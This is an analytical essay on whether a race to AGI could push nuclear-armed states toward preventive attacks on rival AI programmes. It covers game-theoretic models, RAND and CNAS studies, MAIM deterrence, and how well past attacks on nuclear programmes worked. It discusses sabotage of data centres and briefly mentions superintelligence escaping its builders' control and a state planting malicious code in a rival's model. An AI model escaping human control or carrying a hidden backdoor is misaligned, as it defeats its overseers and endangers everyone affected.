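Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, according to Winter-Levy, but they have had little success in forcing it to give up things it cares about, including its nuclear programme. If North Korea's weapons could survive an attack, additional American wealth from AGI would not make an invasion safe.

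A threat of nuclear retaliation is most believable when a country's survival is at stake, and much less believable as a response to a trade restriction, the theft of company secrets or the loss of a small disputed island. Fearon accepts that the first armed forces to make good use of AGI might be able to take marginal territory, in some cases even from a nuclear-armed rival. A country that was dominant below the nuclear level could also make a series of small demands, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war.

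Winter-Levy replies that countries have a poor record of using sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda to coerce nuclear-armed opponents over issues those opponents care about. That record is good evidence about these methods so far, but no country has yet had AGI to make them more effective. Nuclear weapons also do little to deter individuals and small groups. Fearon expects AGI's most serious security effects to come from helping such people make biological or chemical weapons and spread distrust, rather than from making a great power invincible.

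It is harder to say whether nuclear weapons would protect a country's AI programme. The leading state in AI might demand that a rival close its AI laboratories. The rival might risk nuclear war rather than agree if it expected AGI to decide its survival, but it would have much less reason to take that risk if it saw AGI as an ordinary commercial technology.

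## Why can an expected shift in power make striking first look worthwhile?

A government that expected AGI to give a rival power over its survival might risk nuclear war now to prevent that. But war destroys lives and wealth, so two countries should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments that understand this still go to war. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise once it is strong. A rival that is losing ground may then prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

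Robert Powell extended this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make enough concessions along the way to keep the peace. But if the shift is large and fast, even conceding everything now may not compensate the declining state for what it expects to lose later.

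Aschenbrenner hopes that a victorious United States would leave China alone and share the benefits of superintelligence, but by then China could not enforce a promise to do so. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks that finding ways for countries to commit to not misusing superintelligence would reduce the risk of war more than anything else, but would be very difficult.

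### A two-period example

Suppose two states divide something, such as the income from a disputed region, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses an amount *c* to the fighting. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ in the first period and a higher probability *p*₂ in the second.

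If the declining state fights immediately, it can expect

2(1 − *p*₁) − *c*.

If it waits, the most that the rising state can offer in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could expect from a war, which is 1 − *p*₂ − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + (1 − *p*₂) − *c*.

The cost of war appears in both expressions and cancels out. The declining state does better by fighting if

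*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *p*₁.

In other words, it fights if its rival's chance of winning is about to more than double. The table uses *p*₁ = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1.

| Rival's later chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.55 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Fight |

In the second case, both states would prefer an enforceable deal to war. The rising state could concede everything in the first period and promise the declining state 0.55 in the second. The declining state would then get 1.55 in total, compared with 1.5 from fighting, and the rising state would get 0.45, compared with 0.3. But in the second period the rising state could offer only 0.3, and the declining state would accept because it would get no more from a war. The declining state expects this, so it fights in the first period.

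This example assumes that the future counts as much as the present, that both states know the odds, and that only war can stop the shift. It also gives the rising state all the bargaining power. If the declining state could set the terms in the second period, it would get 0.5 instead of 0.3 when *p*₂ = 0.6, and would do equally well by fighting or waiting.

The formula also applies only if the declining state's later bargaining position is worth something, meaning that 1 − *p*₂ − *c* is positive. Otherwise the rising state can get away with offering it nothing later, and waiting is worth at most 1. With *p*₁ = 0.2, fighting is better only if *c* is below 0.6, however strong the rival is going to become. In a nuclear war *c* would be far higher, so the example can explain an attack on a nuclear-armed rival only if the attacker expects to keep the war limited.

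### Why speed and duration matter

A declining state may also doubt that the shift will happen. If *p*₂ has some chance of rising to 0.6 and otherwise stays at 0.2, fighting is better only if that chance is above 50 percent. So two governments with the same forces and the same rival could choose differently if only one expects AGI soon.

The longer the new balance of power lasts, the smaller the shift that can cause a war. If it lasts for *n* periods, the condition becomes

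*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *p*₁/*n*.

If a rival's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.35, the declining state has reason to fight first when the new balance lasts for two periods, but not when it lasts for one. For states that start out equal, one period of disadvantage is never reason enough, because the rival's chance would have to more than double from 0.5. If the disadvantage lasts for five periods, the declining state fights when its rival's chance will rise above 0.6. How long an AGI lead lasts therefore affects the temptation to attack as well as what the leader could do with the lead.

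Pruet and colleagues describe two ways AI might still transform national power. Countries may learn to use capabilities AI already has, or a new generation of models may suddenly make many new uses possible. Learning to use existing AI would probably shift power gradually, whereas such a breakthrough could shift it abruptly.

A three-period version of the example shows why the speed of the shift matters. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.2 to 0.4 in a single step and stays there. Fighting immediately is worth 2.3 to the declining state and waiting is worth at most 2.1, so it fights. If the chance instead goes from 0.2 to 0.28 and then to 0.4, waiting is worth up to 2.34, so the declining state waits in both the first and second periods. Power shifts just as far in the end, but the rising state can spread the concessions that keep the peace over more than one period.

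Another unknown that could influence racing and pre-emption, according to Pruet and colleagues, is how much computing power it takes to reach important capability thresholds. A threshold is dangerous because a country just short of it may be about to gain a great deal of power at once, which could give a rival reason to strike first.

### What changes between nuclear rivals

The cost of attacking a nuclear-armed rival depends mainly on whether the attack escalates. A better calculation for this case is that an attack pays only if

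*q* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Here *q* is the chance, in the attacker's view, that the rival will otherwise come to dominate it, and *e* is the chance that the attack prevents this. *L* is the loss from being dominated, and *C* is the expected cost of attacking, including escalation.

Suppose a country's leaders count being dominated as a loss of 100 and think an attack has a 40 percent chance of preventing it. They also think the attack has a 5 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, which they count as a loss of 300, and would bring other losses of 3. The expected loss from attacking is then 0.05 × 300 + 3 = 18.

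| Believed chance of being dominated | Expected benefit of attacking | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 18 | Wait |
| 60% | 24 | 18 | Attack |

The two rows differ only in what the leaders believe about their rival's future power. They would make the same decision whether or not AGI was really going to give their rival that power. The decision changes when they put the chance of domination at 45 percent.

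But the leaders' belief about whether they will be dominated doesn't always change the decision. If they put the chance of nuclear war at 15 percent, the expected cost of attacking rises to 48, which exceeds the expected benefit of 40 even if they are certain they would otherwise be dominated. With the original 5 percent risk of escalation, leaders who regarded domination as just as bad as nuclear war would attack once they put the chance of domination above 15 percent. The calculation also compares an attack only with doing nothing, and spying, catching up or negotiating might be better than either.

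RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This is consistent with the idea that an expected shift in power can make striking first look worthwhile, but an aggressive response need not be an attack, and the participants' choices did not risk a real war.

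Governments have sometimes risked nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives the example of the United States in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But American leaders then had photographs of the Soviet missiles. According to the paper, it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. It also predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it.

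### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask what would happen politically if technologists were right about rapid progress towards AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists their four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The table applies these variables to AGI.

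| Variable | Raises the risk of attack | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Explosive growth and a decisive military advantage that arrive quickly and last | AI that spreads slowly through economies and armed forces |
| Effectiveness of an attack | A few vulnerable data centres that the rival cannot do without | Dispersed, protected and duplicate data centres |
| Cost of an attack | A belief that the conflict would stay limited | A serious risk of general war |
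| Inevitability of conflict | A rival that seems certain to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | A rival that the state could live with even if it became stronger |

Slow diffusion weakens the incentive to strike first because leaders may think they still have time to catch up. Data centres matter most as targets if AGI depends on "hyperscaling", the use of ever more computing power. If AGI came from a clever method that could run on modest hardware, an attacker would have far fewer targets.

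The incentive to strike first also depends on whether conflict seems inevitable. The two-period example leaves this out by assuming that a stronger state will demand more. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without fighting, partly because the two countries had settled several disputes and Britain was more worried about Germany. A government that expected only commercial competition from an AGI-armed rival would have a small *L*, even if it was sure that the rival would soon be far stronger.

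Burdette and Demelash think the danger of a preventive attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Leaders would also have to believe that force could stop a rival from gaining these advantages without causing a general war that would be just as disastrous for them. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who believed all of this might gamble on war.

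After examining three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. This is a political judgement that nobody can test against previous races to AGI. It is still more persuasive than a bare prediction because they identify what would have to change for the danger to grow. Even a low probability could matter, since a 1 percent chance of war each year would add up to almost 10 percent over a decade.

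Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that people who advise governments may make a preventive attack more likely if they convince leaders that AGI will transform world power. He doesn't think this is enough reason to keep leaders uninformed.

A preventive motive might also work indirectly. German leaders in 1914 wanted to stop Russia's rise, but they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would get the blame. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and that an AI race could make a war there more likely. A government worried about AGI might not bomb a data centre, but it might be less willing to back down in an existing dispute.

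### The leader may want to attack too

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A retitled version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The two-period example also suggests that the strongest state has more reason to attack.

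| State considering an attack | Rival's chance of winning, now and later | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the only AGI, and its rival is about to get one | 0.1, then 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Has no AGI, and an equal rival is about to get one | 0.5, then 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The rival gains 40 percentage points in both cases. The state with the only AGI has more reason to fight because it would probably win, whereas a state fighting an equal is as likely to lose as to win. It would also know from experience what AGI could do, while a state without AGI would have to rely on a forecast. If the new balance lasted for two periods, the state without AGI would fight too, but it would gain less from it than the state with a monopoly.

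An expected shift in power does not always lead to a first strike. After 1945 the United States expected to lose its nuclear monopoly, but it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its arsenal was too small to win quickly. An AGI monopolist facing a nuclear-armed rival would also have to worry about retaliation, unless its AGI had already made a disarming strike possible.

If the state that is behind expects the leader to attack anyone who tries to catch up, it has more to lose by letting the leader finish first. This raises its *q* and gives it more reason to attack early. Reaching AGI first would also not necessarily end the contest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the dangers of AI development could recur at several stages, including long after someone has built AGI.

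### Why the case for racing also gives rivals a motive to attack

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that rational governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and apply them to America's rivals. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would rationally see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might then attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman call this pre-emption, though the usual term is prevention.

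They consider three ways the United States could race without this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but the argument for racing assumes that governments do understand. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but that would require a close race, which the United States could easily lose.

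Starting a full-scale nuclear war would be as disastrous for the attacker as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival could launch a limited attack, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would not risk its cities in response. The attack would only have to destroy enough of the American project to remove its lead. They add that having the option of a non-nuclear attack could make war more likely, because such an attack might seem safer than it was.

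Nuclear weapons may not deter every kind of attack, but the assumptions that give a rival reason to attack the American project also give the United States reason to defend it. If the United States believed that superintelligence would decide its survival, it might treat even a limited attack on the project as a threat to its survival. Its nuclear forces would still be intact, because the attack would have to come before superintelligence existed. For an attack to look worthwhile, a rival would therefore need to believe that Americans cared enough about superintelligence to use it for domination, but not enough to fight hard over losing the project.

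Katzke and Futerman's argument assumes that superintelligence would be decisive, so it is not evidence for that claim. But it does show that anyone who uses the claim to justify racing must also account for the risk of attack. If AI improved military power only gradually, both the case for racing and the motive to attack would be much weaker.

### The race as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to examine why countries might race even if both would prefer not to. In this RAND model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff *A*. The other receives *B*, its gain from adopting the technology later. Both payoffs are positive.

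To illustrate such a game with invented numbers, let *A* be 10 and *B* be 4. If both countries make the same choice, they are equally likely to finish first, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance of finishing first. If an accelerated programme finishes first, the resulting AGI does harm *K* to both countries. The table shows a country's average payoff.

| Harm from haste (*K*) | Country's choice | Payoff if rival chooses baseline | Payoff if rival accelerates |
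|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 7 | 4.4 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | Baseline | 7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Accelerate | 4.8 | 2 |

When *K* is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whether or not its rival does, so both accelerate and get 6, although both would have got 7 if neither had. When *K* is 5, a country prefers the baseline as long as its rival chooses it too, but accelerates if it expects its rival to accelerate. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it better describes a race to superintelligence.

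Abraham and colleagues similarly find that countries are more likely to accelerate if the first-mover advantage outweighs the perceived risks. If the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

The assumption that *B* is positive leaves out the situation that proponents of AGI dominance worry about, in which losing the race means being dominated. *B* might then be −100, and accelerating would again be better whatever the rival did, even with *K* at 5. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, so *K* would be enormous too. If *K* were 100, the trust dilemma would return.

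The game also assumes that somebody will certainly develop AGI, so the two countries cannot agree to stop altogether. It assumes that both have the same beliefs about AGI, so neither can be more alarmed than the other. The model helps explain why a race might continue, but not whether it would end in war, because neither country has the option to attack.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds hostile action. Its first model is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition less stable.

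Repetition makes things worse here, which is surprising because it makes cooperation easier in many games. Suppose cooperation gives each country 3 per round and mutual sabotage gives each 1, while a country that sabotages a cooperating rival gets 5. If sabotage would end cooperation for good, a country does better by cooperating as long as there is at least a 50 percent chance of another round. But a wonder weapon could end the game by leaving the loser unable to retaliate. If there were a 60 percent chance of this after each round, the chance of another round would be only 40 percent, and a country would do better by taking the 5 immediately. These payoffs are also invented, but they suggest one reason why hopes of a decisive breakthrough could undermine cooperation that would otherwise last.

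In Root's final model, the countries also share growing risks from misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous technology, which could make cooperation worthwhile. The results of all these models depend on the payoffs their designers choose. The models help identify which beliefs lead to racing or sabotage, but they are not evidence that governments hold those beliefs.

### Uncertainty can encourage waiting or attacking

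Governments would have to estimate *q* with poor information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count aircraft or missiles, and that tests of AI are often inaccurate. Two countries could therefore look at the same systems and disagree about which was ahead. Both might also expect to win a war, especially if one had secretly broken into the other's networks.

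Doubt can make leaders more cautious about striking first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, in part because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Even accurate intelligence about a growing project might not cause alarm if leaders expect the project to fail. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI closely, but notes that many influential people in China doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence.

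Suppose leaders think *q* is equally likely to be 20 percent or 80 percent, so their average estimate is 50 percent. With the earlier figures for the other quantities, attacking immediately has an expected net benefit of 2. If they could learn the true figure first, they would attack only if it was 80 percent. Waiting would then have an expected net benefit of 7, so they should wait. But if the chance to attack would disappear before they learned the figure, uncertainty could make them hurry, because attacking immediately still has a positive expected net benefit.

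Now suppose that the rival is moving its computers into protected sites, so that by the time the leaders know more, an attack will have only a 20 percent chance of working. Attacking then would not be worthwhile even if *q* turned out to be 80 percent. Waiting has no value, so leaders who follow the calculation will attack immediately, even though there is an even chance that *q* is only 20 percent. Protected data centres make an attack less attractive once they are ready, but a state that sees a rival building them may decide it must attack before they are finished.

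## Would an attack on a rival's AI programme succeed?

An attack on an AI programme destroys equipment that a rich country can replace, so the attacker's real gain is time. A six-month delay could be decisive for a state about to reach AGI itself, but it would be nearly worthless to one five years behind.

### What an attacker would have to destroy

An AI programme needs data centres, electricity, a supply of new chips, trained models and people who know how to make better ones. The replacement times below are rough estimates.

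| Target | Time to replace | What the owner would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | One to three years for a large new site | Other data centres, backups of its models |
| Power supply | Days for a damaged line, a year or more for large transformers | Chips that work once the power returns |
| Chip factory | Three to five years, or more without imported machines | All the chips it has already installed |
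| Trained model | Hours from a backup, months if every copy is gone | Training data, code and methods |
| Researchers | Years to train an expert | Written records and the experts who remain |

Trained models are the hardest of these to destroy. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored as a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The owner can keep copies in several vaults, and its staff would remember which methods had worked. But a model is useless without chips to run it, so data centres are the more promising target.

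An attacker would have a great deal to destroy. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and that worldwide spending on data centres will reach almost $1 trillion. An attack that destroyed $50 billion worth of American equipment would wipe out about four weeks of those companies' spending. Rebuilding would take much longer, because the owner would need new buildings and power connections as well as money.

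Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every *T* months, and an attack destroys a share *d* of the stock but leaves the supply of new chips intact. The country gets back to its earlier level after

*T* × log₂(1 + *d*) months.

If the stock doubles every ten months, replacing half of it takes about six months, and replacing every chip takes only ten. If the stock doubles every two years, replacing half takes 14 months. Export controls that slowed China's supply of chips would therefore make an American attack on its data centres more effective. Real delays would probably be longer, because the formula assumes that buildings and power are ready for the new chips. Even after replacing its losses, the country would have fewer chips than it would have had without the attack.

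A government could shorten the delay by giving its most important project whatever survived the attack, at the expense of everyone else who used AI. If that project had used a fifth of the country's AI chips and the attack destroyed half the country's chips, giving it all the surviving ones would leave it with two and a half times as many as before.

Destroying chip factories would have a longer-lasting effect, but a slower one, because chips already in use would keep working. It would make more sense for a state that feared a rival would build AGI in five years than for one that feared this would happen in five months. The attacker might also need the same factories. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, for example, would hurt nearly everyone's AI industry.

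### Sabotage, cyberattack and missiles

| Method | Likely effect | Deniability | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Slows or spoils work at one project for weeks or months | High, and the victim may blame an accident | Lowest, unless people die |
| Open cyberattack | Shuts systems down until the owner repairs them | Moderate | Moderate, but higher if it affects power or armed forces |
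| Missile strike | Destroys buildings and equipment | Almost none | Highest |

The methods least likely to start a war also tend to do the least damage. But sabotage can help an attacker without doing physical damage, as Oscar Delaney points out in his essay for IAPS. If China planted malicious code in an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might be afraid to use the model in its armed forces.

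Deniability helps an attacker avoid retaliation, but it makes an attack less useful as a warning, because a victim that blames a faulty cooling system learns nothing about its rival's red lines. In seven war games between June 2025 and April 2026, Predd and colleagues gave players a scenario in which China exploited American anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. RAND wrote the scenario, so the games are evidence about how American officials might react rather than about what China would do.

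A missile attack is easier to trace to the country that launched it, but the country under attack may not know what the missiles are carrying. China is developing an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead that could reach the continental United States, according to an American government report described by The Washington Times (2024). American radar operators could not rule out a nuclear warhead until such a missile landed.

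The victim might also misread the purpose of an attack. According to Fortune (2026), David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that data infrastructure will be essential for connecting American aircraft, satellites, missile defences and long-range weapons. If the same data centres served both the armed forces and an AGI project, a strike meant to stop the project could look like the start of a much larger war.

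In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon data centres with drones. Amazon reported that drones had hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings, cut power and disrupted cloud services, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* claims that Iran used missiles and that the strikes knocked American "warfighting capabilities" offline. It gives no source for the military effect, and Amazon's account mentions only drones and damage to its own services. The strikes are good evidence that fairly cheap weapons can disable a commercial data centre, but weak evidence that an attack could stop a rival from developing AGI, because nothing suggests that a leading AI project depended on these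 sites. The sites were also just across the Gulf from Iran, whereas most American data centres are thousands of kilometres from China.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have much more experience of trying to stop nuclear programmes than AI programmes. The United States considered attacking the two largest and decided against it both times. In the late 1940s it did not know where many of the Soviet Union's nuclear sites were. NSC-68, a 1950 government review, rejected preventive war partly because bombing alone probably would not make Moscow surrender.

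In the early 1960s, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme and tried and failed to interest the Soviet Union in joint action. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China tested a bomb the next month. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium and had been watching a suspected reactor at Baotou. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, so bombing Baotou would not have stopped the test.

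The countries that did suffer attacks were weaker, and none had nuclear weapons.

| Attack | Delay | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Disputed, though Iraq never rebuilt the reactor | Iraq started a larger, secret programme |
| Israel on a Syrian reactor, 2007 | Syria never rebuilt it | Syria did not retaliate |
| Stuxnet on Iran's centrifuges, about 2009 to 2010 | Estimates range from almost nothing to about two years | The malware spread to computers outside Iran |
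| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Estimates range from a few months to two years | A 12-day war and much less access for inspectors |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, from February 2026 | Not yet clear | A wider war, including the strikes on Gulf data centres |

Scholars disagree about whether the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the best-known supposed success, really was one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium in secret, and French technicians and international inspectors had access to it. After the attack, Iraq moved to enriching uranium covertly. By one widely cited count, its programme grew from 400 scientists to 7,000. Defenders of the attack argue that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can rule that out, but the 1991 war and the inspections that followed, not the attack, stopped the secret programme.

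The Syrian case is better for the attacker. Syria depended on North Korean help and had a single reactor, which Israel destroyed before it started operating. A country with one irreplaceable site and little expertise of its own is an easy target, and neither the United States nor China is in that position in AI.

Stuxnet probably ruined about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Iran replaced them within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. When saboteurs cut the plant's power in April 2021, Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade than before.

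The 2025 bombing did far more damage. American aircraft hit three nuclear sites, and the Pentagon later claimed they had delayed Iran's programme by up to two years, although an early intelligence assessment had suggested only months. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again about eight months later. They had other reasons, including Iran's missiles, but they evidently did not think the first campaign had ended the nuclear threat.

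In these cases, destroying equipment did not remove a country's knowledge, and sometimes made the country more determined or more secretive. An AI programme may be harder to set back than a nuclear one, because a model can be copied, whereas Iran would have to move its uranium to save it. However, a short delay could matter more in AI. A year could decide an AI race if the leader is only months ahead, while a country that wants a bomb for the next 50 years can accept getting it a year late.

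### How mutual assured AI malfunction is supposed to work

Under MAIM, the system of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The state making the bid could use a superintelligence to threaten its rivals' survival, or it could lose control of the superintelligence, which could then endanger them too. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project without knowing which would happen.

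According to Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, sabotage would become rational when a rival was about to reach superintelligence that could keep improving itself. The essay predicts that the United States would threaten cyberattacks if China got that close, and that China or Russia would do the same if the United States did. Delaney observes that Russia may have even more reason than China to use sabotage, because it has little chance of competing in AI any other way.

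The attacks would escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on its rival's project and might then quietly interfere with training. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and then use missiles. The IAPS essay adds assassinating researchers and, at the extreme, nuclear attacks, including a high-altitude explosion that would damage electronics across a continent. Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to use the more extreme methods.

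Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter governments because a large AI project is expensive to build and comparatively easy to disrupt. A government that expected its rivals to ruin its bid for dominance would have little reason to fund it. They compare this to mutual assured destruction and argue that the AI powers are already in this position, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

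Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the comparison gets the Cold War backwards, because nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, whereas MAIM would have both sides constantly ready to attack first. A state that waits before retaliating in a nuclear war can still strike from its submarines, but under MAIM a state that waits too long may lose its chance to act.

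### When would a state attack?

Mazarr made several of his objections, including the lack of a clear threshold for attack, in an earlier essay with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. He expects superintelligence to come from many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. A state could exploit this by adding 5 percent to its computing power every month, which would double it in about 15 months without any single step looking like a reason for war.

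Delaney replies that a threat can work without a precise line. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. A state could also show where its limits were by starting with small attacks. This reply works well for the early stages, when a mistake would do little harm, but less well for missile strikes, because both governments would want to know in advance what would trigger them.

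David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the race to superintelligence, has argued that the line would have to come well before an intelligence explosion, because rivals might otherwise notice the explosion too late to stop it. But an earlier line would forbid more AI research that might have been harmless, so states would find it harder to accept.

Rivals would also have to be able to tell when someone had crossed the line. Peter Wildeford, who wrote a critique of MAIM with Delaney, doubts that states could observe one another's AI progress well enough. Satellite images can show buildings and cooling towers, but not an improvement in an algorithm. If a government had a 1 percent chance each month of wrongly concluding that its rival was about to reach superintelligence, the chance of at least one such mistake over five years would be about 45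 percent. Mazarr and his colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Supporters of MAIM can point out that a false alarm might lead only to a cyberattack, which both sides could survive. But a cyberattack mild enough to be safe might also be too weak to stop a project that really was dangerous.

### Can the attacker hit enough?

According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If there were 300 targets, each needed four hits, and defences stopped half the missiles, the attacker would have to fire 2,400. Delaney replies that computing power is currently very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. These claims are compatible, because an attacker might interrupt the most advanced training run by hitting a few sites but might have to hit hundreds to keep the country from resuming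 it elsewhere.

The defender could make even the first of these tasks harder by spreading a training run across many sites. If ten linked sites each held a tenth of the computers, losing two would leave 80 percent. The sites would need very fast connections, and coordinating them would waste some computing power. The defender could also put its computers underground. Delaney notes that such protection would be slow and expensive to build, which might give China time to catch up. But a rival that saw protection going up might decide to attack before it was finished, as the calculation in the previous section showed.

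MAIM's threats encourage states to hide, protect and speed up the projects that MAIM is supposed to slow. Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to prevent the attack. A leading state that believed this would want to finish quickly.

To keep MAIM stable, states would have to leave their own projects open to sabotage. The IAPS essay says that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race could favour building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They could also oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and would not need missiles to stop it. But security weak enough for Chinese spies to watch an American project might also let them steal its models, and it might let terrorists in. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous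 AI away from terrorists, so their plan would require systems that are vulnerable to some intruders but secure against others.

Mazarr prefers to disperse and protect AI infrastructure so that an attacker has no hope of success, and to combine this with promises of restraint. Frelinger and Mueller also seek stability without preventive attacks in RAND's "rideout" strategy.

### How likely is MAIM to work?

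Delaney breaks the argument into three claims. China would have to expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which he gives a probability of about 70 percent. It would then have to carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, which he puts at 60 percent. Finally, the United States would have to back down instead of risking a world war, which he also puts at 60 percent. The chance of all three is

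0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

These are one analyst's judgements. The result would be 39 percent if each were ten percentage points higher and 15 percent if each were ten points lower.

The 60 percent estimate for backing down may be too high. Delaney argues that American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that a president could present a slowdown as a response to safety concerns. But a president who gave in after an attack on American soil could look weak. China would also have to slow its own programme, because Washington would have little reason to accept the result if China attacked American data centres while racing ahead. A lasting arrangement would also need a way to check that neither side was secretly continuing.

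Whether MAIM would be desirable is a separate question. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly escape human control might accept a considerable risk of war to slow it down, but those who think it can be controlled, and that a nuclear war could kill most of humanity, probably would not.

### What the CNAS study proposes

The most widely reported discussion of attacking a rival's AI is in *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former national security official in the Obama administration. The study examines how existing or imminent AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. It does not forecast whether or when AGI will arrive.

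Stokes lists five ways in which AGI could affect the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political effects at home and abroad. He writes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a country would have to find tasks that AGI did well and at a lower cost than the alternatives. He also doubts that AGI is as central a goal for China as it is for Silicon Valley.

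The choices change over four phases as AGI gets closer. At first both countries are pursuing it, then one is about to build it, then one has it, and finally both do. Stokes warns that these phases might blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. Mazarr finds the same difficulty in MAIM, and it would make an attack in the second phase especially hard to time. Stokes also warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict or disaster.

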